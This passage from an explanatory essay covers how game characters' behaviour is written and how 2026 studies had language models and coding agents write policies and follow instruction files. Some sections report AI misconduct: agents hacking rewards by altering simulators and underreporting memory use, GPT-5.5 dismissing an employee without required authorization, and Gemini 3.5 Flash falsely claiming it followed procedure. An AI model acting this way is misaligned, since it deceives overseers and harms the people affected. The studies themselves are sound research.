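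The exchanges still had to match in mood. Most have three to five versions for different levels of tension and of sympathy with the player, and each version usually has two to four alternative wordings. Players often thought that two topics were connected when only the tone matched.

Because the events don't depend on each other, the plot is loose. Façade can arrange its 27 main scenes, which Mateas and Stern call beats, in thousands of orders, but few of those orders differ in ways that matter. Mateas and Stern also estimated that the characters' responses to what the player had just done were as immediate and specific as intended about 25 per cent of the time, and that there was little or no response about 10 per cent of the time. They attributed the weaker responses mostly to the limited amount they had managed to write.

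The control code included a drama manager, which chooses the next scene to fit a rising and falling curve of tension. Mateas and Stern felt that 27 scenes were too few to take full advantage of it, which supports the view that content is scarcer than control. However, much of the content was dialogue and acting, which belong to the THEN part of a rule, so we can't tell from the three person-years how long the conditions took.

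### Putting the behaviour in the place

Černý and colleagues reduced the work on pairs in another way. The code for walking to a pub, sitting down and ordering a drink is simple to write, but it grows when it has to cover edge cases, such as a missing innkeeper or a fight in the street. If every villager had its own code for this, each change to the pub would affect all of them.

The game's developers put the code for everyone in the pub into the pub itself, instead of into each villager. A behaviour object combines instructions with data about a place or thing, such as which chairs belong to it. When a villager wants a drink, he requests the "guest" behaviour from the pub, and the game attaches the pub's instructions to his behaviour tree. The pub's code assigns seats and passes orders to the waitress. If a fight breaks out, the upper part of the villager's tree takes over and the pub's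 instructions stop. Developers can write the guest, the waitress and the innkeeper together, and they don't have to edit the villagers when they add a new pub.

With this system, one developer added everyday behaviour to a new village in two days by placing about 60 areas and 200 objects, connecting them and running basic tests. By the time the studio released a public test version, its developers had written 30 types of area and more than 40 types of object. The two days therefore cover the time needed to reuse finished behaviour and exclude the time spent writing it.

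The evidence that behaviour objects made the writing itself faster is weaker. An earlier experiment by the same group compared work with and without behaviour objects for areas. Some measures favoured the objects, but the group considered the results unclear. Černý and colleagues then interviewed all six of the studio's script writers. Four named debugging as one of their most time-consuming activities, and four named updating scripts after changes to the underlying AI system. If that system counts as control code, changes to it created work for the people who wrote the behaviour.

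Coordinating several characters could be hard even when they shared a single object. A bench beside a table held four people, and those in the middle couldn't leave until the person at the end got up to let them out. The person at the end then had to sit down again. Even this tiny part of a villager's day needed its own conditions and sequence of actions.

### How far reuse goes

Behaviour trees suit reuse because a subtree, such as one for taking cover, can serve many kinds of character. *Template Tricks for Behavior Trees*, an article on loading trees from data files, adds that because the trees divide cleanly into parts, they help large teams share the work on complex characters, and gives robotics as a field where teams use them this way.

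Even when characters share a behaviour tree, the numbers attached to their behaviours can become hard to manage. Halo 2 had about 115 behaviours, each with roughly three adjustable numbers for each of about 30 character types. That made about 10,350 numbers, and when an enemy felt wrong, it was hard to tell which number was responsible.

Many of the types were variants, though. A white "elite", one of the game's alien soldiers, was tougher and more aggressive than a red one but otherwise identical. Isla's team let designers give a type a parent and list only the groups of numbers that differed from the parent's. Suppose 10 of the 30 types were basic and needed all 345 numbers, and the other 20 changed 15 numbers each. The designers would have had 3,750 numbers to maintain, just over a third of the original total.

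The team varied the tree in a similar way. It added entries for retreating to the grunts, the game's cowards, and entries for working together to the marines. But the Flood swarms, another enemy, had such different needs that the team built them a separate tree. Sharing helps most when a new kind of character differs from an old one in only a few respects. In the invented city, a second type of guard might take a day to write, while a dog could need all 20 behaviours written from scratch.

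Even short pieces of code can be awkward to share. Černý and colleagues' script writers gave seven examples of code they often copied and pasted, such as a search for a useful object nearby. None had more than eight steps. Their system had no simple way to pass an object or destination to shared code, so copying was easier. They also decided against letting one behaviour object inherit from another, because most of the behaviours had very little in common.

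Sharing also makes characters look alike. Buitron Lopez tried to prevent this in the control code. In the system's market scene, 30 characters shared three definitions, for vendors, guards and visitors. The code recorded each character's recent choices and gave priority to options the character had not tried or had used least recently. One visitor might therefore browse a stall while another rested, without separate conditions for each. Buitron Lopez judged the variety only by watching the scene, so it is uncertain whether players would find these characters less repetitive. Apart from the written conditions, the method also has no way to determine which option makes most sense for a particular visitor.

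### Four ways to write less

If behaviour for each kind of agent and each pair of kinds takes up most of the writers' time, a studio could try to have a machine produce it. The methods differ in when the work is done and how much control the designers keep.

In the first of these, many characters share one learned policy. The computer stores the network once, like Halo 2's tree, and runs it on each character's situation in turn. A small network with 100,000 weights needs about 100,000 multiplications per decision, so 10,000 characters each deciding once a second would need a billion multiplications a second, which an ordinary processor can manage. Kinds of character that train together can also learn how to react to each other, so nobody has to write the reactions for the 66 pairs. But if a designer later changes the thief, the guards may need more training, because they learned to react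 to the old version.

Gotojuch found only a handful of commercial games in 30 years that used learning to control characters during play. One is the Forza Motorsport racing series, whose computer drivers imitate human players. Designers want to understand a character's behaviour and change it quickly, but a neural network has no single condition they can edit. Training also takes data and time, so they can't always try a small adjustment the same afternoon.

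Gotojuch tested an agent in 60 Seconds!, a commercial game in which players race to collect supplies. A hand-written behaviour tree kept overall control, and small models trained on the play of the top-scoring 7 per cent of players made some of the decisions within it. The agent could pursue the game's goals in situations it had not met before, but it did not outperform people in a comparison with 18,947 players. Gotojuch blamed the limited information available to the agent, the data, and faults in the learning software. The result suggests that designers can keep a readable structure around learned parts, though the learned parts here were not yet very good.

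A language model could instead choose every action as the game runs. The studio would write a description of each character, and the model would work out how a guard should treat a thief. The number of decisions makes this expensive. At an illustrative price of a tenth of a cent per decision, 10,000 characters each making one decision every ten seconds would cost a dollar a second.

Grouping characters by archetype reduces the number of model calls, because the model decides once for each group and every member uses the answer. An archetype is a type of individual in a type of situation, such as a shopkeeper caught in the rain. Twelve types of individual and 20 types of situation make at most 240 groups. The model can also return proportions, such as 70 per cent going home and 30 per cent sheltering, and each member then chooses at random using those proportions. Grouping suits a simulation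 that needs the right totals for a city better than a game in which the player follows one shopkeeper all day. Somebody also has to write the conditions that determine which facts put two characters in the same group.

The last option is to have a language model write a program before the game starts and let every character run it. Each decision then takes only ordinary computing time.

| Method | Model calls per hour of play | Cost per hour at the invented price | What designers lose |
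|---|---|---|---|
| Shared learned policy | none | none, after training | conditions they can read and edit |
| Language model for every character | 3.6 million | $3,600 | predictable behaviour and a fixed budget |
| Language model for 240 groups | 86,400 | $86 | differences between members of a group |
| Program written by a language model | none | none, after writing | first-hand knowledge of the code |

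### One program for ten agents

In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Gallego (2026) tested the last method on two small grid worlds with ten agents each. Both are social dilemmas, in which selfish behaviour leaves the group worse off. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can knock rivals out for a while. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and cleaning puts the agent that does it at a disadvantage.

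The language model first receives a description of the world and a set of helper functions, such as one that finds the shortest path. It writes a program that takes the full state of the world and an agent's number, and returns an action. After automatic checks for errors and dangerous operations, all ten agents run the same program. The model then receives its code with the results and writes a better version. Gallego allowed three rounds of improvement.

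The main measure was efficiency, the total reward that the ten agents earned per step. These are the results with Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, next to two simpler methods:

| Method | Gathering | Cleanup |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, which learns a value for each action by trial and error | 0.77 | −0.16 |
| Hand-written program that walks to the nearest apple | 1.29 | 0.10 |
| Gemini's first program | 3.71 | 0.45 |
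| Improved program, with feedback on reward only | 4.58 | 1.79 |
| Improved program, with feedback on reward and social measures | 4.59 | 2.75 |

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 did less well, with 3.53 and 1.37 under the fullest feedback, but it also beat both simpler methods. Both were weak baselines. The hand-written program only fetched apples, so the experiment doesn't show how the models would compare with a skilled author. The Q-learner used a table, and a neural network with far more training might have done better.

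The social measures included how equally the agents shared the rewards and how long the apples lasted. They helped in Cleanup because a low reward can have two opposite causes. If too few agents clean, the apples stop growing. If too many clean, they give up reward while few are left to pick. The reward alone doesn't show which happened, but apples that run out early point to too little cleaning, and very unequal rewards point to too much. Models given the social measures wrote programs that sent more agents to the river as the pollution rose, while models given only the reward fixed the number of cleaners in advance. There were only three runs of each version, and the ranges for Gemini overlapped, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

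The work in this study comes at the start, when a language model writes and improves the program. This took only a few calls, and the finished program can run any number of episodes. One episode lasts 1,000 steps, so ten agents make 10,000 decisions, and asking a language model for each would take 10,000 calls. Adding an eleventh agent would need no new code in principle, although the best number of cleaners might change.

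Gallego's ten agents, however, are all of one kind, so they avoid the most laborious part of the invented city, which is working out the pairs of kinds. The program can still give them different jobs. The agents also have access to the complete state of the world, which makes their predicates as easy to write as those in a game. Gallego names larger worlds and agents with different programs as next steps.

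Designers have more control over a program than over a neural network, because they can read the program, test it and change a line. They need to check what the program changes as well as how well it scores. In a separate test, Gallego told another model, Claude Opus 4.6, to look for ways to cheat, and it found five. Its programs altered the simulated world directly and raised the reward by up to 59 times. The social measures also improved, so a designer who looked only at the scores would have thought the agents were cooperating. Gallego found no such cheating in the ordinary runs.

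## Can language models write and maintain the conditions?

In Gallego's experiment, Gemini wrote the first version of the programs, including their conditions, from a description of the world and what it had learned in training. It then revised the code after seeing the results.

In principle, a language model's existing knowledge could replace interviews with an expert, and so could a coding agent, which writes, runs and revises code in a loop. The model's knowledge is quick to collect, but somebody has to check it, and it may not cover the task. The agent can discover conditions from its own failures, but it needs somewhere to run the code and a way to tell good results from bad.

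### Asking the model what it knows

Garrido-Merchán and Puente (2026), in *Good Old-Fashioned Artificial Intelligence meets Generative Artificial Intelligence*, built expert systems without interviewing an expert. Their program starts from a topic, such as Plato, and works outwards:

1. It prompts a language model for a set number of related concepts and for the relations between them.
2. It turns each answer into a line of Prolog, a programming language based on logic, and keeps the model's explanation beside it as a comment. A typical line records that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet*.
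3. It repeats the request for every new concept until it reaches a chosen depth.
4. It removes duplicates and checks that the file is valid Prolog. An expert can then read and correct it.

To measure accuracy, they generated about 300 lines on each of 25 topics in history, literature and philosophy, then checked ten random lines from each file against encyclopaedias and academic sources. Of the 250 lines checked, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 got two wrong (99.2 per cent accuracy) and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 got one wrong (99.6 per cent). Some lines were Prolog housekeeping rather than facts, so the sample contained fewer than 250 facts.

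An automatic check of 76 facts against Wikidata, a public database, confirmed 36, flagged 26 as wrong, and could not compare the other 14. Of the 26 flagged facts, 24 were correct, but the checker had matched them to the wrong entry, such as the 1948 film of *Hamlet* instead of the play. In total, 60 of the 62 facts it could compare were correct.

Garrido-Merchán and Puente estimate that about 900 facts cost 35 cents and about 750,000 cost $325. At the larger collection's price per fact, 30 million facts, matching the number of assertions in Cyc, would cost about $13,000, compared with the $200 million spent on Cyc. A real collection of that size would contain more repeats and more obscure facts, so the cost and the error rate would probably both be higher.

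But few of these lines are conditions. Most record facts, such as that Plato founded the Academy, whereas MYCIN's rules gave the conclusion to draw when five things were true at once. The accuracy figures measure only whether the lines are true, and nobody used the systems to make a decision. The final test loaded 25 more files and queried each for a single concept.

People have also written a great deal about Plato and Shakespeare, whereas R1 needed facts about Digital's components that were only partly written down, and exceptions that its experts recalled only when they saw a mistake. A model trained on public text would probably have known few of those facts or exceptions.

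### Weng's Heuristic Learning

*Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how a coding agent can find conditions by experiment. Jiayi Weng maintains EnvPool, software that runs games and simulated robots for AI research, and wanted players that could test it without the computation a neural network requires. Weng gave the job to OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running the model GPT-5.4.

A plain request for a strategy for the video game Breakout produced a mediocre player. The low score didn't reveal the cause, since the program might have misread the screen, confused the controls or followed a bad strategy. Weng therefore asked Codex to maintain a whole system of code, tests and records, a process Weng calls Heuristic Learning:

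1. Try the actions and examine the observations to work out what they mean.
2. Write detectors for useful facts, such as the position of the ball.
3. Write a policy and run complete games.
4. Log the score, settings and notes for every trial, and record replays.
5. Study the logs and replays to find out why the policy failed.
6. Edit the code, simplify it and rerun earlier tests in case the edit has broken something.

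The system stores what it learns in code, without changing any neural network. The tests and replays protect its old abilities.

In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Codex first worked out which of the game's 128 bytes of memory held the positions of the ball and the paddle. Once it had these predicates, it improved the policy in three main steps.

| Score | Fault | What Codex changed |
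|---|---|---|
| 387 | the ball followed a repeating path that hit no more bricks | if no points come for 1,024 steps, shift the paddle's aim to one side |
| 507 | the paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls | aim only three steps ahead of such a ball |
| 839 | the shifted aim pulled the paddle away from the ball late in the game | after 432 points, reduce the shift as the ball comes close |
| 864 | none, since this is the maximum score | |

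Weng suspects that a person would have responded to the 387 result by making the paddle more accurate, although it already returned the ball well. The video and log showed that the ball was stuck in a loop and had to be nudged out of it. TEIRESIAS also worked from a specific mistake, but a physician had to supply the missing condition, whereas Codex supplied its own.

Codex later replaced the memory reader with code that found the ball and paddle by their colours on the screen. This version reached 864 after 14,504 more game steps, with one threshold lowered. The conditions hardly changed because they referred to the ball's position, not to how the program obtained it.

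The simulated robots needed changes to the control code as well as better conditions. Ant is a four-legged robot in the physics simulator MuJoCo, and the policy has to control its eight joints. Codex started with a rhythmic gait that scored 2,291 and reached 3,162 by adding steering feedback and refining the rhythm. It then changed the control code so that, at every step, the program tried dozens of small corrections to the gait in a physics model, carried out the start of the best one and planned again.

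After further tuning, the average score on Ant was 6,006 over five runs. A similar combination of gait rules and planning scored 11,837 on HalfCheetah, a two-legged robot. Weng says both scores are within the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns from rewards by trial and error. But nearly half of the final score on Ant came after Codex added planning, which needs an accurate model of the robot's physics.

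Weng then ran the process on 57 Atari games with no human help. Each game was run three times with screen images as input and three times with the game's memory, for 342 runs in total. On a scale where 1 matches a human player, the median score after about a million game steps was 0.32 with images and 0.26 with memory, clearly ahead of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. By about ten million steps, Codex had reached 0.81 and 0.59, but two versions of PPO had overtaken it with 0.88 and 0.92. The step counts leave out the computing that Codex used to read logs and write code.

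The weakest result was on Montezuma's Revenge, a game that requires long sequences of exact moves before any reward. One run scored 400 points, but its program replayed a fixed route of 86 longer moves and hardly responded to events in the game. Weng concludes that some games need search and long-term memory as well as ordinary IF statements.

### Were rules too expensive to maintain?

Weng argues from these results that hand-written rules failed for economic reasons. Somebody adds a rule to fix one case, it breaks another, somebody adds an exception, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. In Weng's view the rules had some use, but "humans could not afford to keep maintaining them." Weng compares maintaining them to spinning thread by hand before there were machines for it, which one person could do, but not on an industrial scale.

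XCON's costly upkeep fits the description, but its rules changed largely because Digital's products did. Weng used Breakout, which never changes, to test whether an agent could revise a program many times in a short project without breaking it. That is an important part of maintenance, and it is why MYCIN's builders reran old cases overnight, but Weng didn't test whether an agent could keep up with years of new requirements.

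Weng's account also describes one person's work with one agent, on well-known games. Several other 2026 studies tried similar methods on other tasks, with stronger comparisons.

### Text games

*AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, cheap Google model, to write programs that choose moves in 16 one-player text games, such as blackjack and the sliding 15-puzzle. The search kept many versions of each program and usually revised the promising ones, but occasionally tried others. A version scored zero if it made an illegal move, and otherwise 0.5 plus half of the game's reward.

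After an average of 89.4 revisions, the programs earned a mean reward of 0.870. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.2, which chose every move itself at a high reasoning setting, earned 0.844, and Gemini 2.5 Pro earned 0.707. The programs beat GPT-5.2 in three games, lost in five and tied in eight, so their higher mean depends on a few games. The difference in running costs was much clearer, since testing GPT-5.2 at two settings cost about $640 and the finished programs cost almost nothing to run.

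Lou and colleagues left two-player games out of this experiment because a good player has to reason about the opponent, often by searching ahead during the game. For those games, the code only checked whether a move was legal, and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the move. With this help, Flash won 56.3 per cent of its games against Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2 per cent. The legality-checking code made no mistakes in test runs of 145 one- and two-player games. The method suits legality checks because the game immediately reports every illegal move.

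### Robots, mazes and a missing fact

*When are LLMs Sufficient Policy Optimizers for Sequential RL Tasks?* (Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill, 2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro with the best of several reinforcement learning algorithms on 19 tasks. The model was given the code for the observations, actions and reward, but not the code for how actions changed the environment. It wrote ten policies in each round and received the results of the best one before writing the next ten. It matched or beat reinforcement learning on 15 tasks, and on 11 it needed less than a tenth as many steps.

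The 15 include two ties in which both methods failed. Both tasks used randomly generated boards where the player had to visit two special squares in the right order before going to the goal. A player that went straight to the goal got no bonus and no hint about the squares. When Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill told the model about the squares, it wrote a policy that visited both. The condition was easy to write, but the feedback barely helped the model discover it.

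Gemini did worse than reinforcement learning on four of the six MuJoCo tasks, including Ant and HalfCheetah, where Weng's agent, Codex, had done well. Gemini wrote and tuned simple controllers that push harder the further a joint is from its target, whereas Codex had added planning with a physics model. Planning may not explain the whole difference, because the two studies also used different language models and tools, but Weng's score for Ant before planning suggests that planning explains a lot of it.

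Gemini did much better with a robot arm when it could specify how the hand should move and other software controlled the joints. It beat reinforcement learning at picking up and placing objects and learned all four arm tasks in fewer steps. So whether a model can write good conditions depends partly on the actions available to it.

The model's prior knowledge also complicated the comparison. In one test the model reproduced the layout of a maze from published documentation, so Hatgis-Kessell and Brunskill replaced the maze with a new one. With a well-known benchmark, it can be hard to tell whether a model found a condition by experiment or learned it from its training data.

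### Reading the simulator's source code

In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) let Codex, using GPT-6 Astra, read the simulator's source code before it wrote a policy. The finished policy received only the observations a learned policy would get. It beat the standard reinforcement learning algorithm on 15 of 16 tasks.

One policy controlled a squad in the strategy game StarCraft. Its long-range units, called Stalkers, followed a rule much like the guard's:

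```
IF   an enemy Zealot (a close-range fighter) is within 2.8 map units
THEN retreat
```

For a few steps after a Stalker fired, the threshold rose to 5.7, so the unit would shoot, back away and shoot again.

Codex also used failed runs to tune thresholds. A simulated two-legged walker kept falling because its body moved ahead of the supporting foot. Codex lowered a speed threshold in two rules from 0.29 to 0.22, which let the walker switch legs earlier. The walker then stayed upright for a full run.

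Zhang and colleagues repeated the work without the source code to find out how much it had helped. The table lists five of the 16 tasks.

| Task | Reinforcement learning | Codex without source code | Codex with source code |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, eight marines against nine (wins) | 95% | 79% | 85% |
| StarCraft, battle in a corridor (wins) | 0% | 94% | 99% |
| Maze that requires memory (successes) | 22% | 100% | 100% |
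| Walker on easy ground (score) | 209 | 236 | 296 |
| Walker on hard ground (score) | −96 | −28 | −13 |

Access to the source code improved the result on eight tasks, made it slightly worse on three and made no difference on five. Codex could therefore learn most of what it needed by running its policies. The number of steps it took varied enormously. Codex needed 1,789 steps for a maze with a locked door, while DreamerV3, a learning program that builds its own model of the world, needed 400,000. For the walker on easy ground, Codex needed 529,773 steps, a little below the 633,333 that PPO needed to reach the same target. DreamerV3 got higher final scores than Codex with the walker on both kinds of ground.

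The source code helped much more when Codex couldn't run anything and had to work from recordings. In a simulated kitchen where most recordings showed incomplete work, having the source raised its score from 41 to 96. Codex was still weak at robot locomotion from recordings, averaging 60 against 81 for the best learning method.

Small changes to a task could ruin a policy. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the marines' range of vision from nine units to five, wins fell from 85 to 4 per cent. After Codex revised the code once without testing it, wins fell to 2 per cent. Reinforcement learning won 95 per cent of these battles. A single untested revision won 94 per cent of battles with ten marines against eleven, but failed completely with 27 against 30. In several mazes, one untested revision restored a perfect score. It is probably easier to predict from the code how one player will move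 through a maze than how 57 units will fight.

### Controlling fluids

Engineers use small jets, heaters and moving surfaces to reduce drag or calm a flow, and simulating the results is slow. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) gave coding agents the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning on 13 such problems. The best program written by an agent beat the best learned controller on eight, matched it on two and lost on three. In a turbulent channel, it cut drag by almost 40 per cent, compared with about 30 per cent for the learned controller. OpenAI supported the experiments, which mainly used its Codex agent.

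One controller that Codex wrote had to flatten waves in a thin film of falling liquid. It measured each wave's shape upstream, then waited 11 steps for the wave to arrive before firing a jet. Codex added this delay without being told to. When Garnier and colleagues increased the number of jets from five to ten, Codex kept the controller's structure and changed a few numbers, including the delay, which it cut to eight steps. After about 500 more episodes, the new version beat the best learned controller. This is better evidence for Weng's argument about maintenance than the Atari scores are, because here the task changed and Codex revised its old rules instead of starting again.

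More predicates didn't always help. In a test on flow around a cylinder, the agent received extra measurements of pressure and rotation from the whole flow. Its best controller scored −0.33, worse than the −0.12 it got with the ordinary sensors, and the best learned controller scored almost exactly zero. Garnier and colleagues suggest that the extra information gave the agent too many possibilities to search. Langley and Simon's astronomers had gained accuracy from new properties, but they had designed those properties for the task.

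Codex cost about $12 per problem. Results varied widely by agent. On seven of the problems, using a scale where a score of 1 roughly matches the best learned controller, Codex averaged 1.13, two Claude models 0.98 and 0.88, and Gemini 3 Pro 0.50.

### When people keep the control code

In most of these studies, the agent wrote the conditions and the control code together. *VULCAN* (Dwivedula, Saxena and colleagues, 2027) separated the two. It covers software that manages computers, such as a cache, which keeps copies of useful data and must discard some when full.

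At first, Claude models could write the code that decides what a cache discards however they chose. The best program from one search underreported its memory use, so it could store more than the limit allowed and looked better than it was. In another experiment, four of ten programs changed counters that they were only supposed to read. One had a memory bug that the tests never triggered. When the model could only choose among eight objects preselected by an existing rule, these errors disappeared, along with nearly all the improvement.

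In Vulcan, people write the code that starts a decision, stores past measurements and carries out the result. A language model writes a short function that ranks the options or calculates a number. The model can use ready-made statistics, such as a recent average, but must write in a restricted language that prevents endless loops and most memory errors.

The clearest result came from scheduling jobs on rented cloud computers. Some are cheap, but the provider can take them back at any time, so a program has to decide when to pay full price to finish a job by its deadline. Vulcan's scheduler treated cheap computers as scarce, and switched to full-price ones sooner, if they had been available in less than 35 per cent of past checks or had never stayed available for long. Its savings over a simple greedy scheduler were 4.9 times those of the best scheduler designed by people and 1.7 times those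 of one from an unrestricted search.

Vulcan's savings were about 2.6 times smaller without the ready-made statistics, so good predicates accounted for much of the benefit. A search cost $5 to $15.

For these tasks, the conditions were easier to hand over to a language model than the code around them, which suggests that conditions are not always the hard part. But Dwivedula and colleagues used Claude models from 2025, and newer models may make fewer errors in the surrounding code.

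### Where the method stops

Most of these successes relied on a program that scored each new version of the policy, and a score can miss something important. In *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write controllers for hot steel rolling, in which rollers squeeze a heated slab thinner over several passes. A controller decides how much to squeeze, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

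The best controller from 52 searches scored 55.5 on eight test jobs, while a simple controller with three hand-written rules scored 41.0. Only one search found the best controller, and the median search scored 30.4, so a company that ran the search once would probably have done better with the hand-written rules. In a larger test of 81 jobs, the best controller broke force or torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the hand-written one.

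The best controller stalled on jobs outside the range of the tests. This problem didn't show up in its score, because none of the eight test jobs caused a stall. Siboni and colleagues had also used an automatic prover to prove key safety properties of all 174 controllers in their collection, but none of those properties required the controller to make progress. A person had to notice that the requirement was missing. The team's solution was to keep several different controllers, simulate each on a new job and use the best, which puts the choice of controller back into control code.

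An agent can also raise the score by cheating, as Gallego's test with the simulated rivers and apples showed. Garnier and colleagues therefore barred their agents from changing the simulator, reading its hidden variables or copying it to look ahead. Those prohibitions are also rules that people had to write, though for the agent to follow.

Perception is another limit. Codex could find a ball by its colour, and it used similar tests to detect enemies and supplies in a first-person shooting game. But Weng cannot imagine an agent writing ordinary code that recognizes, without a neural network, the thousands of kinds of object in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Weng suggests that small neural networks should recognize these objects and pass the results to the rules.

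Opponents who adapt are harder still, and these studies hardly test them. The enemies in the StarCraft battles follow a fixed program, so the rule to retreat at 2.8 units keeps working. A human opponent could learn that distance and stay just outside it. Somebody would then have to keep revising the rule or add control code that predicts what the opponent will do next.

Weng expects a system that only adds rules to turn into a "big ball of mud" that even an agent can't safely change. Weng thinks the difficulty depends much more on how many rules, tests and past decisions an edit has to take into account than on the number of lines. Weng's Atari instructions therefore told Codex to simplify the program after every new best score and check that the score hadn't dropped. That worked for small programs, but no study here followed an agent maintaining thousands of rules for several years.

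### Conditions, maintenance or feedback?

The experiments suggest that writing conditions isn't inherently slow. An agent can write a threshold, test it and replace it for a few dollars, and it sometimes finds a condition that people had missed. But the agents were most reliable where testing was fast and automatic. Codex's untested revisions won at most 34 per cent of battles in four of nine altered StarCraft set-ups, and Gemini never found the two special squares because the score didn't guide it to them.

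This suggests that feedback was a large part of the old bottleneck, and a coding agent would not have removed that part. In R1's 1979 test, a panel of six experts spent about an hour on each order. If an agent had needed 89 revisions, as in the text games, and the experts had checked one order after each, the checking would have taken more than 500 person-hours. MYCIN's builders could rerun old cases automatically, but a physician still had to judge new ones. In both projects, the experts' time would soon have limited the agent's progress.

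Weng's explanation fits XCON's later years better. By then Digital knew the task well and had many past orders on record, and much of the labour went into updating rules for new products without breaking old ones. An agent that could make those changes cheaply might have saved many person-years, as long as someone supplied correct data about the products.

Researchers could test the two explanations by giving an agent a large rule base on a subject that keeps changing, along with the error reports that its human maintainers receive. If the agent kept the rules accurate with no extra help from experts, the labor of editing was probably the main obstacle. If it spent most of its time waiting for someone to say which answers were wrong, the obstacle was a lack of feedback.

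## Are written instructions to language models hand-written rules again?

A coding agent can turn conditions into code, but people also write conditions in plain English and leave a language model to apply them as it works. A system prompt is text that a developer puts before every conversation, for example to tell a customer-service model when it may offer a refund. Coding agents also read instruction files stored with a project, such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) lists six places where such an agent finds instructions, including the descriptions of its tools and the user's request. A different person has often written each one.

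*Guardrails Beat Guidance* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extracted 25,532 rules from 679 instruction files on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 65 per cent were facts about one project, such as where it keeps an access key. Many of the others have no IF part ("write clear code") or only imply one ("run tests before committing").

### One rule written both ways

Panavas, Minus and colleagues (2026), in *HANDBOOK.md*, tested agents on office work under company handbooks of 20 to 124 pages. One handbook forbids staff to start dismissing anyone without written authorization from the HR director or the employee relations specialist. As IF-THEN rules, this might be:

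```
IF    type of request           = dismissal
  and written authorization by  = HR director or
                                  employee relations specialist
THEN  start the dismissal

IF    type of request           = dismissal
  and written authorization by  = anyone else, or nobody
THEN  hold the request and escalate it
```

Before a program can use these rules, somebody has to define the types of request and store authorizations in a form the program can check. An email that says "Today is Sam's last day, please close the accounts" satisfies neither rule until someone classifies it. A language model can read the email, recognize a dismissal and search the inbox for the authorization. It can also handle exceptions the rule doesn't mention. If the HR director writes that a deputy is standing in this week, a language model can work out that the deputy's signature counts, while the IF-THEN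 version rejects the signature until somebody edits the rule.

But a language model can start the dismissal even when the conditions don't hold, which the control code of an ordinary rule-based system would prevent. In one test task, a vice-president with no authority over dismissals emailed an order to dismiss an employee immediately. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 carried out the order in every trial that Panavas and colleagues examined. In one trial, the model looked for written authorization from the two named people, noted that there was none, and went ahead anyway. The condition was clear and the model evaluated it correctly, but it failed at the step from the condition to the action, which MYCIN's control code handled.

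Sometimes the model doesn't check the condition at all. Another handbook required laboratory results from the past six months. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash sent an insurer a request based on a result that was one day too old, without ever opening the laboratory file. It reported that it had followed the procedure strictly.

In July 2026 the best of 30 model configurations, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, met every requirement in 36.2 per cent of trials. A month earlier no model had reached 22 per cent. Tasks averaged about 13 requirements, and allowing a single miss roughly doubled the leading models' scores, so these models were following most of the handbook in most trials.

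### How many rules can a model follow at once?

Small error rates add up as the number of rules grows. If a model follows each rule 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it will follow all of 10 rules in about 90 per cent of cases, but all of 80 rules in only about 45 per cent.

Real models do worse than that. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) had five models write short essays under 10 to 160 rules, most of which required or banned particular words. A program checked every rule. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke no rules.

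| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | 120 or 160 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8 | 75.0 | 23.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9 | 82.5 | 31.2 | 1.9 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0 | 59.4 | 11.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5 | 45.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8 | 35.0 | 9.4 | 0.6 | 0 |

Sonnet's result with ten rules corresponds to following each one about 99.4 per cent of the time. At that rate it would have followed all 40 rules in 77 per cent of its essays, but it did so in only 24 per cent. Adding rules therefore seems to make the model less likely to follow each one. Some of the drop may come from the task, since an essay of limited length has to fit in more required words.

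In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) avoided that problem with a task whose rules can't interfere with each other. Each rule replaces one word with another in a meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old OpenAI model, could handle 37 or 38 such rules while making 95 per cent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19. Newer and larger models can probably handle more, but XCON had 6,200 rules in 1987 and its control code didn't skip any of them.

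Huang and colleagues found similar results with more realistic work. They gave 12 models 60 coding jobs, each with 25 to 35 rules. The models followed between 72.1 and 85.9 per cent of the rules that applied. A model may obey a rule only because it would have done the same thing anyway, so the researchers also scored the rules that went against the models' habits. Every model did worse on these, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. The exact percentages are uncertain because another language model judged most of the results, and in an earlier check it agreed with people only 69 per cent of the time.

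*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) describes an agent that followed countable rules, such as length limits, much better than rules about its manner. The agent praised or validated people in 52 per cent of its turns, despite a strongly worded instruction not to.

Models can also misjudge a condition that looks mechanical. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), models had to give a note a certain label if it mentioned a code word. All but the smallest models followed such rules 85 to 96 per cent of the time overall. When the note contained only a longer word with the code word inside it, such as "velvetwood" for "velvet", they were right in 28 to 31 per cent of cases. A one-line program that compares whole words would get all of these right.

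### What rules do for a coding agent

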